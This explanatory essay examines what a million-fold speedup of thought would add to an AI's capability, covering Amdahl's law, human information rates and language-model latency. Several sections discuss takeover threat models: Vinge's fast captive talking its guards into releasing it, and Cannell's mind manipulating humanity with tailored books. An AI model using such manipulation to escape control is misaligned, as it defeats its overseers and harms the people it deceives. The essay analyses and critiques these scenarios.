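# A mind running a million times faster than a human: what speed of thought adds to the capability of AI

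## What it means for a mind to think faster

In writing about artificial intelligence, speed of thought means how much thinking a mind completes in a given amount of ordinary time. A well-known thought experiment isolates speed by imagining a mind no cleverer than a human that runs a million times faster and is otherwise unchanged. It would have the same memory, habits and blind spots, and would need the same number of steps to reach a conclusion, but each step would take a millionth of the time. Writers on AI risk use the case to ask what speed alone would add to a machine's capability, and how dangerous a machine could be if it were no wiser than the people who built it.

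The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave such a mind its usual name, speed superintelligence, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The EA Forum entry *Speed superintelligence* follows Bostrom in defining it as a system that can do whatever a typical human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom distinguished it from two other kinds of superintelligence. The companion entry *Collective superintelligence* describes the first as a large number of smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system across many general domains. *Quality superintelligence* describes the second as a system at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent.

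### Four quantities that "faster" can refer to

Bostrom's categories describe whole systems. It helps to compare real systems on four separate quantities, since one can change without the others. Serial speed is the rate at which one mind completes steps that each depend on the step before. A translator working on a long novel has greater serial speed if she finishes each sentence in half the time. Parallel scale is the number of minds, or copies of one mind, working at the same time. A publisher increases it by hiring ten translators and giving each a few chapters. Throughput is the total thinking done per unit of calendar time, which can be measured here by the pages all the translators finish in a day. Quality of thought is how good the ideas are for a given amount of thinking, so it is higher for a translator who finds a better phrase in the same hour.

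One mind running a million times faster than a human has the same throughput as a million ordinary minds, a million years of thinking in each calendar year. They differ in latency, the delay before one step ends and the next can begin. If a proof needs a thousand steps, each of which takes a mathematician a day and uses the result of the last, the fast mind needs 86 seconds. A million ordinary mathematicians need almost three years, unless one of them finds a shorter route, because nobody can start a step until the previous one is finished. Most work is less ordered than this, and *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, describes collectives as especially good at tasks that people can break into parts.

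### Subjective time

Subjective time is how long a human would need to do the same thinking as the fast mind. It equals calendar time (the time on clocks in the outside world) multiplied by the speedup factor (how many times faster than a human the mind thinks). The term does not imply that the machine feels time pass. At a speedup factor of a million, the conversions are as follows.

| Calendar time | Subjective time |
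|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | about 17 minutes |
| 0.1 second | about 28 hours |
| 1 second | 11.6 days |
| 31.6 seconds | 1 year |
| 1 hour | about 114 years |
| 8-hour working day | about 900 years |
| 1 week | about 19,000 years |

These years count all 24 hours of each day. A person who worked eight hours a day, every day, would need about 2,700 years to do as much thinking as the fast mind does in a single eight-hour day.

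To the fast mind, everything outside it slows down by the same factor. Light covers only 300 metres per subjective second, a little less than sound covers in an ordinary second. A cup falling from a one-metre table takes five subjective days to reach the floor. A network delay of a tenth of a second, which a person barely notices on a call, lasts 28 subjective hours, so exchanging messages with a distant computer is like corresponding by post. A colleague who takes ten seconds to reply keeps the mind waiting for almost four subjective months. *Superintelligence 5* records Bostrom's suggestion that such a mind might cope in part by being very tiny or by living in a virtual world.

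### Amdahl's law

Few tasks consist of thinking alone, and a formula from computer engineering gives the overall gain when only part of a task speeds up:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that is sped up, s is the factor by which it is sped up, and S is the speedup of the whole task. If the original duration is 1, the unchanged part still takes 1 − p and the accelerated part takes p/s, so S is 1 divided by their sum. For a fast mind, 1 − p is the waiting share, which is the fraction of a task's calendar time at human speed that faster thinking does not shorten, such as time spent on experiments, manufacture or waiting for other people's replies.

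Suppose a chemist's project lasts ten days, with nine spent thinking (p = 0.9) and one spent waiting for a reaction to run. If the chemist thought a million times faster (s = 1,000,000), the nine days of thought would shrink to less than a second, but the reaction would still take a day, so the project would go just under ten times faster. A further thousandfold increase in thinking speed would save less than one more second. Hill and Marty (2007), in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, show that the overall speedup S approaches 1/(1 − p) as s grows without limit. For a project to go even half a million times faster, waiting could make up no more than about one millionth of the original time, or 32 seconds in a year of work.

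The law grew out of a paper by Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, called *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*. He was arguing against colleagues who expected progress to come from joining many computers together. The paper contains no equation. Amdahl observed that "housekeeping" of data took up about 40% of the instructions computers executed, and that this work seemed to have to be done in sequence. He estimated that this overhead alone would limit throughput to five to seven times the sequential rate, even with generous allowances for special-purpose equipment. Effort spent on parallel processing would therefore be wasted without nearly equal gains in sequential speed. The same limit applies to modern chips if s in the formula is the number of processors. Hill and Marty calculate that 1,024 processor cores speed up a program by a factor of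 only 91 if 1% of it has to run in order.

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed task, so it limits the gain on a given plan of work but doesn't rule out a better plan. In a note to a 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel pointed out that on larger problems the sequential part can shrink to a negligible share of the work. A fast mind could also change the work it does. The chemist's successor could replace the reaction with a calculation, or use the subjective millennia while the reaction runs to plan the next fifty projects.

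### How a language model produces text

People now apply these ideas mostly to language models, programs trained on large bodies of text to predict what comes next. A model processes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. To produce one token, the model turns the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by large tables of learned values and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again at the first layer for the next one.

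This makes the basic procedure serial in two ways, since each layer needs the output of the layer below and each token needs all the tokens before it. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an online essay, estimates that a typical large model has around 100 layers, each with at least two matrix multiplications that must happen one after the other. A data centre can serve thousands of conversations at once, which raises throughput but does not make the next word in any one of them arrive sooner.

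The essay argues that clock speed is a poor measure of how fast an AI thinks, because a chip does almost nothing in a single tick. Synapses in the brain fire between 1 and 100 times a second, while the clock in an AI chip ticks about a billion times a second, and some people conclude from this that AI already thinks many orders of magnitude faster than humans. The essay estimated that chips of the early 2020s took about 20 milliseconds, or some 20 million ticks, to produce one token. That estimate is now dated, but the objection to counting ticks still holds.

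Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses when working on a problem, for instance to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. For a language model, thinking longer largely means producing more tokens. An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act. The program carries out the steps the model writes, such as running code, searching the web or sending a message. It then adds the results to the text and calls the model again, until the task is complete or the budget runs out. Each round therefore includes both producing tokens and waiting for something outside the model to respond.

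### Why there is no single measure of thinking speed

Calculating how many times faster than a human a system thinks requires a human rate to compare it with, and people have several. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found an average reading speed of 238 words per minute for English non-fiction and 260 for fiction. *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018) recorded 168,000 volunteers, who typed an average of 52 words per minute; the fastest tenth typed more than about 78 and the slowest tenth less than about 26. The volunteers were copying sentences on a typing-test website, so the figure is weak evidence of how fast people compose. For speech, *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate* (Brysbaert and Vantieghem, 2023) tested 94 Dutch speakers on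 several tasks each.

The table sets these rates against an imaginary system that writes 5,200 words per minute.

| Human activity | Words per minute | Speedup of the imaginary system |
|---|---|---|
| Typing (copying) | 52 | 100 times |
| Reading aloud | 160 | 33 times |
| Talking | 176–180 | 29 times |
| Silent reading, non-fiction | 238 | 22 times |
| Counting to ten as fast as possible | 327 | 16 times |

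The speedup factor for a single machine can therefore be anywhere between 16 and 100. This uncertainty hardly matters to an argument about a million-fold speedup, but it can make a claim of "twenty times faster than a person" meaningless.

The choice of unit matters too. The Dutch participants talked faster than they read aloud in words per minute but slower in syllables per minute (247 talking, 283 reading aloud), because they used short words when they talked about their lives. Brysbaert and Vantieghem also found practically no correlation (−0.03) between how fast people could articulate and how fast they read silently. Silent reading speed correlated with vocabulary instead, and ranged from 129 to 878 words per minute in this small group.

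Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, tried to compare all such activities by counting bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. An advanced typist produces ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. They obtained similar figures for StarCraft players and for people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded, and concluded that human behaviour in general runs at about that rate, while the senses take in roughly a billion bits per second. Their individual estimates, however, range from 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review of human information rates, describes the 10-bit figure as contested. Estimates for speech also depend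 heavily on the method. One widely used estimate is 39 bits per second across 17 languages, but *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) puts conversational English at 13, since a listener who follows the context can predict much of what comes next.

Reaction time is separate from writing speed, so a system can write faster than anyone talks and still be slow to answer. According to *Ultra Instinct*, an essay by a robotics developer, chat models in 2025 took about half a second to begin a reply, whereas people in conversation respond to one another several times a second.

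All of these rates measure input, output or response, not the thinking behind the words. A mathematician may spend a year on a three-page proof, so writing speed is a poor measure of how fast she thinks. The thought experiment avoids this problem by assuming that the same mind goes through the same steps, only faster. For actual machines, the fairest comparison is the calendar time that a person and the machine each need to reach a result of the same quality. The ratio of those times will vary from task to task.

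Whether a million-fold speedup would matter in practice depends first on whether physics allows any machine to take steps that quickly when each step depends on the one before. If it does, the next question is whether a mind of human quality would keep improving its answer over a subjective century, which is not obvious, since it might just repeat itself. The value of speed also depends on how much of a task is thinking and how much is waiting for things to happen in the outside world, especially for the tasks that people worry about most, such as swaying a population, finding flaws in software or building a weapon. A final question is whether one fast mind could do anything that a million ordinary minds, working at once over the same calendar time, could not.

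## The thought experiment and what its authors concluded

### A change of pace and nothing else

The idea of running a mind at a different speed is older than the electronic computer. The American psychologist William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), reported calculations by the naturalist Karl Ernst von Baer. People notice about ten separate events in a second. If they noticed 10,000, and a lifetime still held the same number of impressions, they would live for less than a month. Someone born in winter would have to believe in summer without experiencing it, as we believe in the heat of the Carboniferous era. Animals would move too slowly for anyone to see the motion, and the sun would seem to stand still. James also described the reverse, a being that has a thousandth of our sensations in a given time and lives a thousand times as long. He wrote that winters and summers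 would pass for it like quarters of an hour, though by his own factor a three-month season would seem to last a little over two hours.

James stopped at a factor of a thousand, but von Baer had gone on to a million by shortening the month-long life another thousandfold, to between 40 and 42 minutes. People with lives this short would never see grass grow and could not hear any sound that we can hear. A philosopher among them, born at six o'clock on a summer evening, would tell his grandchildren that the sun had been sinking all his life and that the world would probably end in a generation or two.

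Von Baer wanted to show that nature looks the way it does to us partly because of the pace at which we live. So he gave his imaginary people no new senses or abilities, the same restriction as in the modern thought experiment. But he also shortened their lives in proportion to their pace. Someone who lives 40 minutes at a million times our speed has only as many thoughts as someone who lives 80 years at ours, and can do no more with them. Later writers let the fast mind run for weeks or years of calendar time, and every conclusion they draw about its power depends on that change.

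Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used a thought experiment much like von Baer's in an essay on ethics. In a passage that Tomasik quotes in *Sentience and clock speed* (2011), they imagine an upload, a person's mind copied into a computer program. If the upload ran a thousand times faster than the original brain and watched the world through a camera, the outside world would appear to it a thousand times slower. They were asking how the subjective rate of time should affect our treatment of a mind that can feel. If subjective time is what counts, an hour of pain on our clocks would be six weeks of pain for the upload.

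### A captive with time to think

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) used the thought experiment to argue against the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought people could use superhuman machines safely by confining them and examining what they produced. Vinge asked readers to imagine being shut in a house with only a limited data link to their masters, who think a million times more slowly. He argued that the captive could surely come up with "helpful advice" over some years of the captive's own time, and that this advice would incidentally lead to freedom. If so, confinement would fail even against a mind that was faster than its guards but no cleverer.

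The guards' reading speed makes this harder than it sounds. At the 238 words per minute that Brysbaert found for non-fiction, they would read only about 1,250 words in ten years of the captive's time. That is hardly enough time for one exchange, so the captive could not wear them down in argument and would have to rely on preparing each short message for years. A real conversation, spread over a working day, would take the captive about 900 subjective years. Vinge expected such a mind to "burn out in a few weeks of outside time", but three weeks is more than 57,000 subjective years, so by his figures the captive would probably have time to be patient.

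Yudkowsky (2008) used the same million-fold speedup in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He supposed that an AI able to do some 19,000 years of thinking a week would use that time to find a way to manufacture things very quickly, after which events would move at its pace rather than ours. He wanted to correct what he saw as a habit of underrating intelligence. In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) complained that the phrase "artificial superintelligence" makes people think of a machine with only book learning, good at chess and mathematics. Social skill, persuasion and long-term strategy also come from the brain, and he saw no reason why a machine should lack them. He advised designers to assume that an AI would have almost unlimited power, since a design that is safe only while the machine is weak is flawed.

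His short story *That Alien Message* puts human beings in the position of the fast mind. A signal reaches Earth at one bit per second. Within five hours people notice that it almost repeats itself from the 16,385th bit, and that the bits fall into groups of 32, each made up of four groups of eight. They guess that the signal is a picture, with 512 groups to a row and four numbers giving the colour of each point. But neighbouring groups differ less along a row than between rows, which does not fit an ordinary picture on a square grid, so they have to reconsider. The senders turn out to live far more slowly than the people studying them, so humanity has a very long time to think about each piece of data and learns far more from it than the senders would have expected.

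The story makes it easier to believe that a mind with enough time could learn a great deal from very little evidence, but it is weak support for that claim because an author can decide that the evidence will be sufficient. It also increases the number of minds working in parallel and the quality of their thought along with the time available, since a whole civilisation works together on the message and Yudkowsky gives its people an average IQ of 140.

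### A mind that can write but hardly program

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, worked out in the early 2010s what such a mind could do from one day to the next. He imagined engineers copying the circuits of the human cortex in memristors, electronic components that store information and compute with it in the same place, much as synapses do. He estimated that the memristors would cost around 200,000 dollars and that the finished machine might draw a megawatt of power. In his scenario, the mind grows up in a simulated world and one day learns that there is another world outside, which runs a million times more slowly.

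Its first problem is that its computers belong to the slow world. Dividing their speeds by a million gives the following.

| Outside | As the fast mind experiences it |
|---|---|
| Processor running at 1 gigahertz | 1 kilohertz |
| Screen showing 60 frames per second | one frame every 4.6 hours |
| Program that takes 32 seconds to compile | 1 year |
| Connection carrying 1 gigabyte per second | 1 kilobyte per second, about the speed of an early 1990s modem |

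No graphics chip can produce the 60 million frames per second that the mind would need to see smooth motion, so Cannell puts it in a dark room with a text terminal. Programming there would be miserably slow. He has the mind wait a subjective year to compile even a simple program, that is, to translate it into instructions the machine can run. That estimate is too long, since a small program often compiles in about a second, but the mind would still wait twelve subjective days before each test. Escaping onto the internet looks no better, because the mind would spend subjective centuries on the software and need thousands of graphics chips to run one copy of itself at ordinary human speed.

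Writing takes almost no computing power, because the computer only has to accept the characters. Reading is also manageable, because text needs little bandwidth. Cannell's mind therefore studies evolutionary psychology, linguistics, marketing and the history of religions, among other fields, and starts to write. At one book per subjective year, it finishes a book every 30 seconds. He concludes that the easiest machines for it to take over are the seven billion human brains. No single text would convince everybody, but he thinks that for each person there must be some message, fitted to that person's language and beliefs, that would work. He cites as a precedent the founding of Islam, in which one man thinking at normal speed produced a book that turned scattered tribes into a world power.

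One book per subjective year is indeed a million books per calendar year, and slightly more if each takes exactly 30 seconds, but the audience limits what that output can achieve. Someone reading at 238 words per minute needs seven hours for a book of 100,000 words, during which the mind would write another 840. Writing a tailored book for each of seven billion readers would take it 7,000 calendar years. If it instead divided one calendar year of thought equally among them, it would have about an hour and a quarter for each person, including any research into who they were. With only a thousand chosen people, it could spend a thousand subjective years on each. Speed is therefore much more useful against a few people, such as Vinge's guards, than against the whole world, unless readers pass the message on themselves, as Cannell expected.

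His precedent also suffers from selection bias, because many people have written books meant to change the world and we remember the few that did. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky warns of the same bias in accounts of political movements, since history books dwell on those that had an effect and leave out the vast majority that didn't. It would take experiments to find out how much a well-prepared text can influence a reader, and the scenario assumes the effect is large.

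Cannell's readers raised several other objections at the time. One was that a factory that could build a fast brain out of memristors could presumably use them to build fast computers too, giving the mind suitable machines to work with. This matters because persuasion is the better strategy in the scenario only while computers are slow. The defence is that memristors help most with work that many components can share, so a program whose steps have to run in order would gain much less. One reader replied that a mind with so much time could learn to redesign its programs so that more of the work ran in parallel.

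Another objection was that slow compilation need not leave the mind idle. It could open many terminals and work on one component while the others compiled. On a large project it would do the work of a whole team of programmers. Under Brooks's law, a rule of thumb in software engineering, adding people to a late project makes it later, partly because the newcomers have to communicate with everyone else. A single mind switching between tasks would avoid nearly all of that communication. Cannell probably understates what the mind could do with software, even if each wait is as long as he says.

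Several readers doubted that anything like a person could stand the life he described. One remarked that even monks do not go months or years without hearing another voice. A simulated world might provide company, but the faster the mind runs, the less detail ordinary hardware can give that world. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* raises a similar doubt about a fictional room in which far more time passes inside than outside. Somebody might come out after a few weeks with a dozen doctorates, but also aged 40, having spent the best years of life in what is effectively a prison cell. The essay questions why anyone would choose this over living those years in the ordinary world. That is a good reason for a person to stay out of the room, but it has less force for a machine, which does not age in the same way and whose owner may decide how long it runs. A mind that closely copied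 a human one could still go mad, though, and Vinge's remark about burning out suggests that he expected something like this.

Readers also asked why the mind would want to persuade anybody. Its builders would have known what they were making and would presumably expect to work with it. Once it had their support, it might do better to help them design faster hardware than to write to strangers. Cannell explains how a fast mind might gain influence, but gives no particular reason why it would seek any.

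### Speed in later warnings about AI

Bostrom's main example of speed superintelligence in his 2014 book was a whole brain emulation, a detailed simulation of a particular human brain. He wrote that an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Readers don't need a new theory of intelligence to accept from this example that superintelligence is possible, because an existing mind on fast enough hardware would qualify. Bostrom expected such a mind to prefer working with digital objects, since the material world would seem almost frozen. Cannell's conversions show that digital objects made for humans would also be very slow.

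In 2022 Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, described a way of using speed to explain the danger of AI to newcomers. In about twelve years of making the case, he had found that people asked for a single story of how AI might go wrong, thought of a way to prevent it, and stopped worrying until he told them another. So he began instead with a film of people on a railway platform, seen from an arriving train and slowed down until they hardly move. He then asked his listener to imagine a year in which AI systems all over the world make decisions and act ten million times faster than people do. To those systems the year would last ten million years, and humans would seem about as active as plants. Critch concluded that a digital civilisation could develop in many ways during that time, and that few of them would take much account of humans.

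Critch had tried this on about 30 people, half of whom watched the film. He reported that all of them seemed more thoughtful afterwards, and that those who had watched the film spent considerably longer coming up with their own ideas about what could go wrong. He was judging reactions to his own argument in conversation, and he reported no random assignment or measurements. His impression is some evidence that the comparison holds people's attention, but it doesn't help establish whether the comparison is accurate.

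The camera recorded 1,300 frames per second and the film plays at 50, so one viewer calculated that it is slowed by a factor of only 26. At a factor of ten million, the four or five seconds it records would last almost a year and a half, so the film understates the difference in speed. Other readers thought it overstated the difference by treating fast decisions as fast actions. One gave the example of a military drone that normally waits for a human operator's permission to fire. An AI could remove that wait, but the drone would still have to fly to its target. Because the energy of a moving object rises with the square of its speed, making the drone move a hundred times faster would take at least ten thousand times the energy, which existing drones and power supplies cannot provide.

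One reply is that some of the waiting would disappear, because people can choose to take themselves out of the process, and in a war or a competitive market those who leave more decisions to machines may beat those who do not. The other is that the argument does not need such a large speedup. One reader thought a factor of ten million implausible on present hardware, but considered a factor of a hundred quite plausible and believed the argument mostly survived at that speed. A rival that gets a hundred days of thinking for each of ours would be formidable, and arguing about the exact factor can distract from that.

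Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they say that the laws of physics allow minds tens of thousands of times faster than ours, and perhaps millions or billions. They use a working figure of 10,000, which comes from comparing transistors with neurons and allowing a thousand consecutive transistor operations for each nerve impulse. They do not offer it as a prediction of what a full simulation of a neuron would need. They use the figure to argue that the human brain is nowhere near the limits of what is possible and that an advantage on one or two dimensions could be decisive. As a comparison, they cite the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains were no different from those of the people they defeated. Besides speed, they list freedom from sleep, the ability to make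 copies and the sharing of experience between copies, and they count better quality of thought as a further advantage.

### Whether speed can replace quality

Vinge thought that speed alone would leave out the most important part. He called a human-level mind with a faster clock "weak superhumanity". Strong superhumanity would be something more, though he admitted he could not say exactly what it would be like. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would ever add up to a human insight. He plainly thought it would not, unless someone first rewired the dog's brain. He said most speculation about superintelligence was based on the weak kind, and that people who wanted to understand the future should think about the strong kind.

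Yudkowsky quoted the dog example in his 2008 chapter and agreed that differences in quality matter most. He argued that the range between a dull person and Einstein, which people think of as the whole scale of intelligence, is a small dot on the scale from an amoeba to a human. On this view, even a very fast Einstein would still be within the human range.

The dog example shows convincingly that speed cannot give a mind an ability it lacks altogether. It is less clear that this limits a fast human. Dogs do not write anything down or build on what earlier dogs discovered, so a thousand years of dog life is mostly the same few years repeated. People do both, and they got from stone tools to spacecraft with brains much like the ones they started with. A fast mind would have enough subjective time to make the same progress, but it would have too few people to argue with and would wait a long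 subjective time for the results of its experiments. Vinge's analogy would apply to it fully only if some ideas are as far beyond us as algebra is beyond a dog. Nobody can give an example of such an idea, since we would at least partly understand any idea we could describe.

The physicist David Deutsch denies that there are any such ideas. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that human beings are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that anyone can explain. He compares them to general-purpose computers, which can all run the same programs given enough time and memory, and so differ only in speed and memory. Deutsch believes that minds crossed a similar threshold with humans, and that there is no higher one to cross. On his view, dogs are below the threshold, and no machine could surpass us in the way that we surpass dogs. Strong superhumanity would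 be only much more speed and memory.

If Deutsch is right, the thought experiment has stronger implications, because a fast mind could in principle understand anything that a superior one could. But his argument is philosophical, and no one has proved that human understanding is universal in the way that computation is. He also mentions memory, which the thought experiment leaves at the human level. A mind that forgot as people do would lose most of its first subjective century by the third, unless it kept thorough notes and had time to read them.

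Another problem with the phrase "given enough time" is that the time needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps in a problem. Suppose a mind is looking for the solution to a puzzle, and each further step doubles the number of possibilities to check. A million-fold speedup lets it look only 20 steps further ahead, because doubling 20 times multiplies the possibilities by about a million. If each step multiplies them by ten, it gains only six steps. A better mind working at ordinary speed might gain much more by seeing at once that nearly all the possibilities were hopeless. So even if two minds can eventually reach the same ideas, quality may help more than a million-fold speedup on some problems. On a problem with a known method and a lot of routine work, speed would be nearly all that mattered.

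The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked instead whether a mind that was too slow would still count as intelligent. His essay *Fast Thinking*, in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), is a reply to John Searle's Chinese room. Searle imagined a man who gives sensible answers in Chinese, without understanding a word, by following written rules for arranging the characters. Dennett objected that working through such rules by hand would be enormously slow, and that speed is part of what we mean by intelligence. A creature that cannot work out what matters in its surroundings in time to act on it is not intelligent in practice, however elaborate its thinking.

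Speed and quality are hard to separate when there is a deadline. A chess player who finds the best move after her time has run out has lost, and someone watching could reasonably say that she played worse. Dennett's argument supports the importance of being fast enough, but it does not imply that more speed always helps. Once a mind can keep up with its surroundings, thinking faster makes it more intelligent in Dennett's sense only if it faces a fast-moving opponent or task.

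Bostrom took a middle position, arguing that each kind of superintelligence could eventually develop the technology to build the others, so all three could achieve the same things. He ranked quality superintelligence highest for what a mind can do directly, without first building a better one. On this view, a fast mind of human quality might be dangerous mainly because of what it could design.

### What the argument has to assume

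Getting from a faster mind to a dangerous one takes several premises, and the versions above do not all need the same ones.

1. Some physical machine can carry out the steps of human-level thought at something like the stated speed, one after another, with its memory keeping pace. Von Baer did not need this, because he was describing how nature would look. Critch's argument can manage with a factor of a hundred.
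2. The mind stays sane and keeps producing new ideas over very long stretches of subjective time, with little company and little news from outside. Vinge's captive needs to last for years or centuries, and Cannell's writer for a million years if it is to write its million books.
3. The problems that matter are ones a human-level mind could solve if it had long enough. The dog is a warning about this premise, and Deutsch's universality is the strongest claim in its favour.
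4. The waiting share of those problems is small, or the mind can find another plan in which it is small. Cannell made this central when he chose writing over programming.
5. People respond to what the mind sends them in roughly the way it intends. Vinge needs this to hold for a handful of guards, whereas Cannell needs it for a large part of the human race.
6. Nobody else can keep up. A million ordinary people working on the defence would do as much thinking per day as the fast mind, and the guards might have fast machines of their own to check its messages.
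7. The mind wants something that its makers would not allow. Speed supplies no motive, and a fast mind with harmless aims would get through a great deal of harmless work.

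## Whether a million-fold speedup is physically possible

### Transistors and neurons

The usual argument that machines could think much faster than people compares transistors, the switches in a computer chip, with neurons, which signal by electrical pulses called spikes. If a transistor switches a billion times a second and a neuron fires a hundred times, the ratio is ten million, which is ten times what a million-fold speedup would seem to need.

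Yudkowsky and Soares get their more cautious figure of 10,000 by dividing this ratio by the 1,000 consecutive flips that they allow for each spike. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* starts with a model of the brain that they consider too simple, in which each neuron is either firing or silent and fixed circuitry works out which neurons fire next. Such a device would run at the speed of its transistors. But real spikes vary in strength and timing, and a device with fixed circuitry could not learn. So they imagine hundreds of transistors recording the strength of a single spike, and 999 interactions altering that strength one after another as the spike travels. They regard this as a very generous allowance. Transistors that work in parallel add no delay, so only the longest chain of dependent steps affects the speed.

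The 1,000 steps cover only the passing on of a spike, not the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. Yudkowsky and Soares say that scientists have no agreed figure for that computation, but they would be surprised if it needed a chain of well over 1,000 flips, since biology tends to do things in parallel. The whole estimate depends on this educated guess. Their reasoning also supports a speedup of well under a million, because a million-fold speedup on the same hardware would leave only ten flips for each spike.

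### From clock ticks to tokens

The AI researcher Ege Erdil had objected to this kind of comparison in 2024, in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. His argument is based on delays inside the chip. The clock of the A100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2020, ticks a little more than once a nanosecond (a billionth of a second). Fetching a number takes about 30 ticks from the nearest memory and 200 to 350 from the next nearest. Starting an operation also takes time, so even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds (millionths of a second). One large enough to make good use of the chip takes about 100 microseconds. A large model performs about 200 of these in sequence for each token, so Erdil estimates 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second.

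Erdil described this rate of 50 tokens per second as not too far from human reading speed. At three quarters of a word per token, it is 2,250 words a minute, which is about nine times the average Brysbaert found for reading non-fiction, but far below 10,000 times.

His estimate of 20 milliseconds assumes that the operator wants to use the chip efficiently. At the minimum of 4.5 microseconds each, 200 multiplications would take less than a millisecond, and the model could produce about 1,100 tokens a second if each chip had little enough work to do. The estimate therefore applies to a language model run efficiently in the early 2020s, and doesn't establish how fast one could run if the operator used the chips inefficiently.

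In the discussion below the essay, Erdil added that a machine's speed depends on how demanding the task is. Computers multiply numbers at least ten billion times faster than people do, but he estimated that a language model writes only about twenty times faster than a fast typist. Better text also takes longer to produce. GPT-4, for example, was slower per token than its predecessor. Fast switches are therefore weaker evidence that fast thought is possible, because nobody knows how many sequential steps human-quality thinking needs, and it might need more than today's models use.

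### What a million-fold speedup would require

Suppose that human thought runs at five tokens a second, or 225 words a minute, which is close to silent reading speed. A mind a million times faster would produce five million tokens a second, or one every 200 nanoseconds. If each token had to pass through 100 layers, each layer would have to finish in 2 nanoseconds, about two clock cycles of a typical AI chip. Light travels 60 centimetres in that time. Erdil's 20 milliseconds per token is 100,000 times too slow.

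The figure of five tokens a second is an assumption. In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt used 500 tokens a minute, or about eight a second, based on research into inner speech. That research put silent thought at 380 words a minute, but also found that people think in flashes of words, which would come to about 4,200 words a minute if written out as full sentences. At a million times the higher rate, a layer would have only a tenth of a nanosecond to run, in which light travels 3 centimetres.

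The total amount of computation is much less of a problem. Erdil estimates that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, about the same as one H100, the Nvidia chip that followed the A100. An H100 draws 700 watts, so a million brains' worth of computation would need a million chips and 700 megawatts, compared with 20 megawatts for a million human brains at 20 watts each. In September 2026 the research institute Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. Cooling and networking would add to the 700 megawatts, but the total would still be close to what one existing site can draw.

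The speedup would need far less hardware and power if human-quality thought took no more computation than running a language model. Erdil estimates that a large model of the time needed between 10^11 and 10^12 operations per token. Generating five million tokens a second would then take the arithmetic capacity of 500 to 5,000 H100s, which would draw at most 3.5 megawatts. The estimate based on the brain is at least 200 times higher because, on Erdil's figures, the brain does far more arithmetic per word than a model does. On either estimate, a large data centre could match the throughput of the imagined mind, but it would be difficult to do all that work in a single chain of thought.

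### Trading throughput for latency

Language models run as slowly as they do partly because their operators choose to run them that way. To produce a token, a chip has to read all the model's learned values (its weights) from memory, or at least all those it needs for that token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of chip designs, explains that the chip uses the weights only once before the next step, so the circuits that do the arithmetic are mostly idle while the weights are being read.

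In *How fast can we perform a forward pass?*, the essay where he derived the estimates he later used in his forecast for 2030, Steinhardt considers a small model with 16 layers, each a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, running on one A100. A forward pass is one trip through all the layers, which yields one token. Reading the tables takes 330 microseconds and the arithmetic takes 1.6, so the chip spends about half a percent of the time on arithmetic. If it handles 256 conversations together, it still reads the tables only once. The whole batch takes about 400 microseconds, so the chip does 256 times as much work while each conversation waits only slightly longer.

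Operators therefore process conversations in large batches. *Token economics* (2026) compares this to a train timetable, with 2,000 to 3,000 tokens departing together about every 20 milliseconds. The interval is roughly the time a chip needs to read its whole memory once. Nvidia's Rubin chip, for example, reads its 288 gigabytes at 20 terabytes a second, which takes about 15 milliseconds. A request that just misses one batch may wait 20 milliseconds for the next to start and another 20 for it to finish. Each conversation gets about 50 tokens a second, the same speed that Erdil calculated by adding up matrix multiplications. Most customers have little reason to pay for more, since they can't read that fast. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* assumes that users expect at least 35 tokens a second.

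An operator can gain speed by dividing each table among several chips. In Steinhardt's example, splitting the work over four A100s cuts the time for a layer from 25 microseconds to about 6. He then considers dividing the work further, past the point where the chips run efficiently. Each chip multiplies a square block of the table by a batch of inputs, so its work is proportional to the square of the block's side times the batch size. Dividing both the side and the batch size by k divides the work by k³. But smaller pieces make worse use of the memory, so the chip runs at 1/k of its former efficiency and the step takes 1/k² as long.

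This is the origin of a rule quoted in discussions of AI timelines, that cutting throughput by a factor of k raises speed by a factor of k². The quoted wording is usually that of *What will GPT-2030 look like?* With k = 5, an operator loses four fifths of the total output and gets text 25 times faster. Steinhardt's middle forecast for 2030 was a model five times as fast as a person, with a likely range from half human speed to twenty times. Applying the rule with k = 5 would raise the middle forecast to 125 times human speed.

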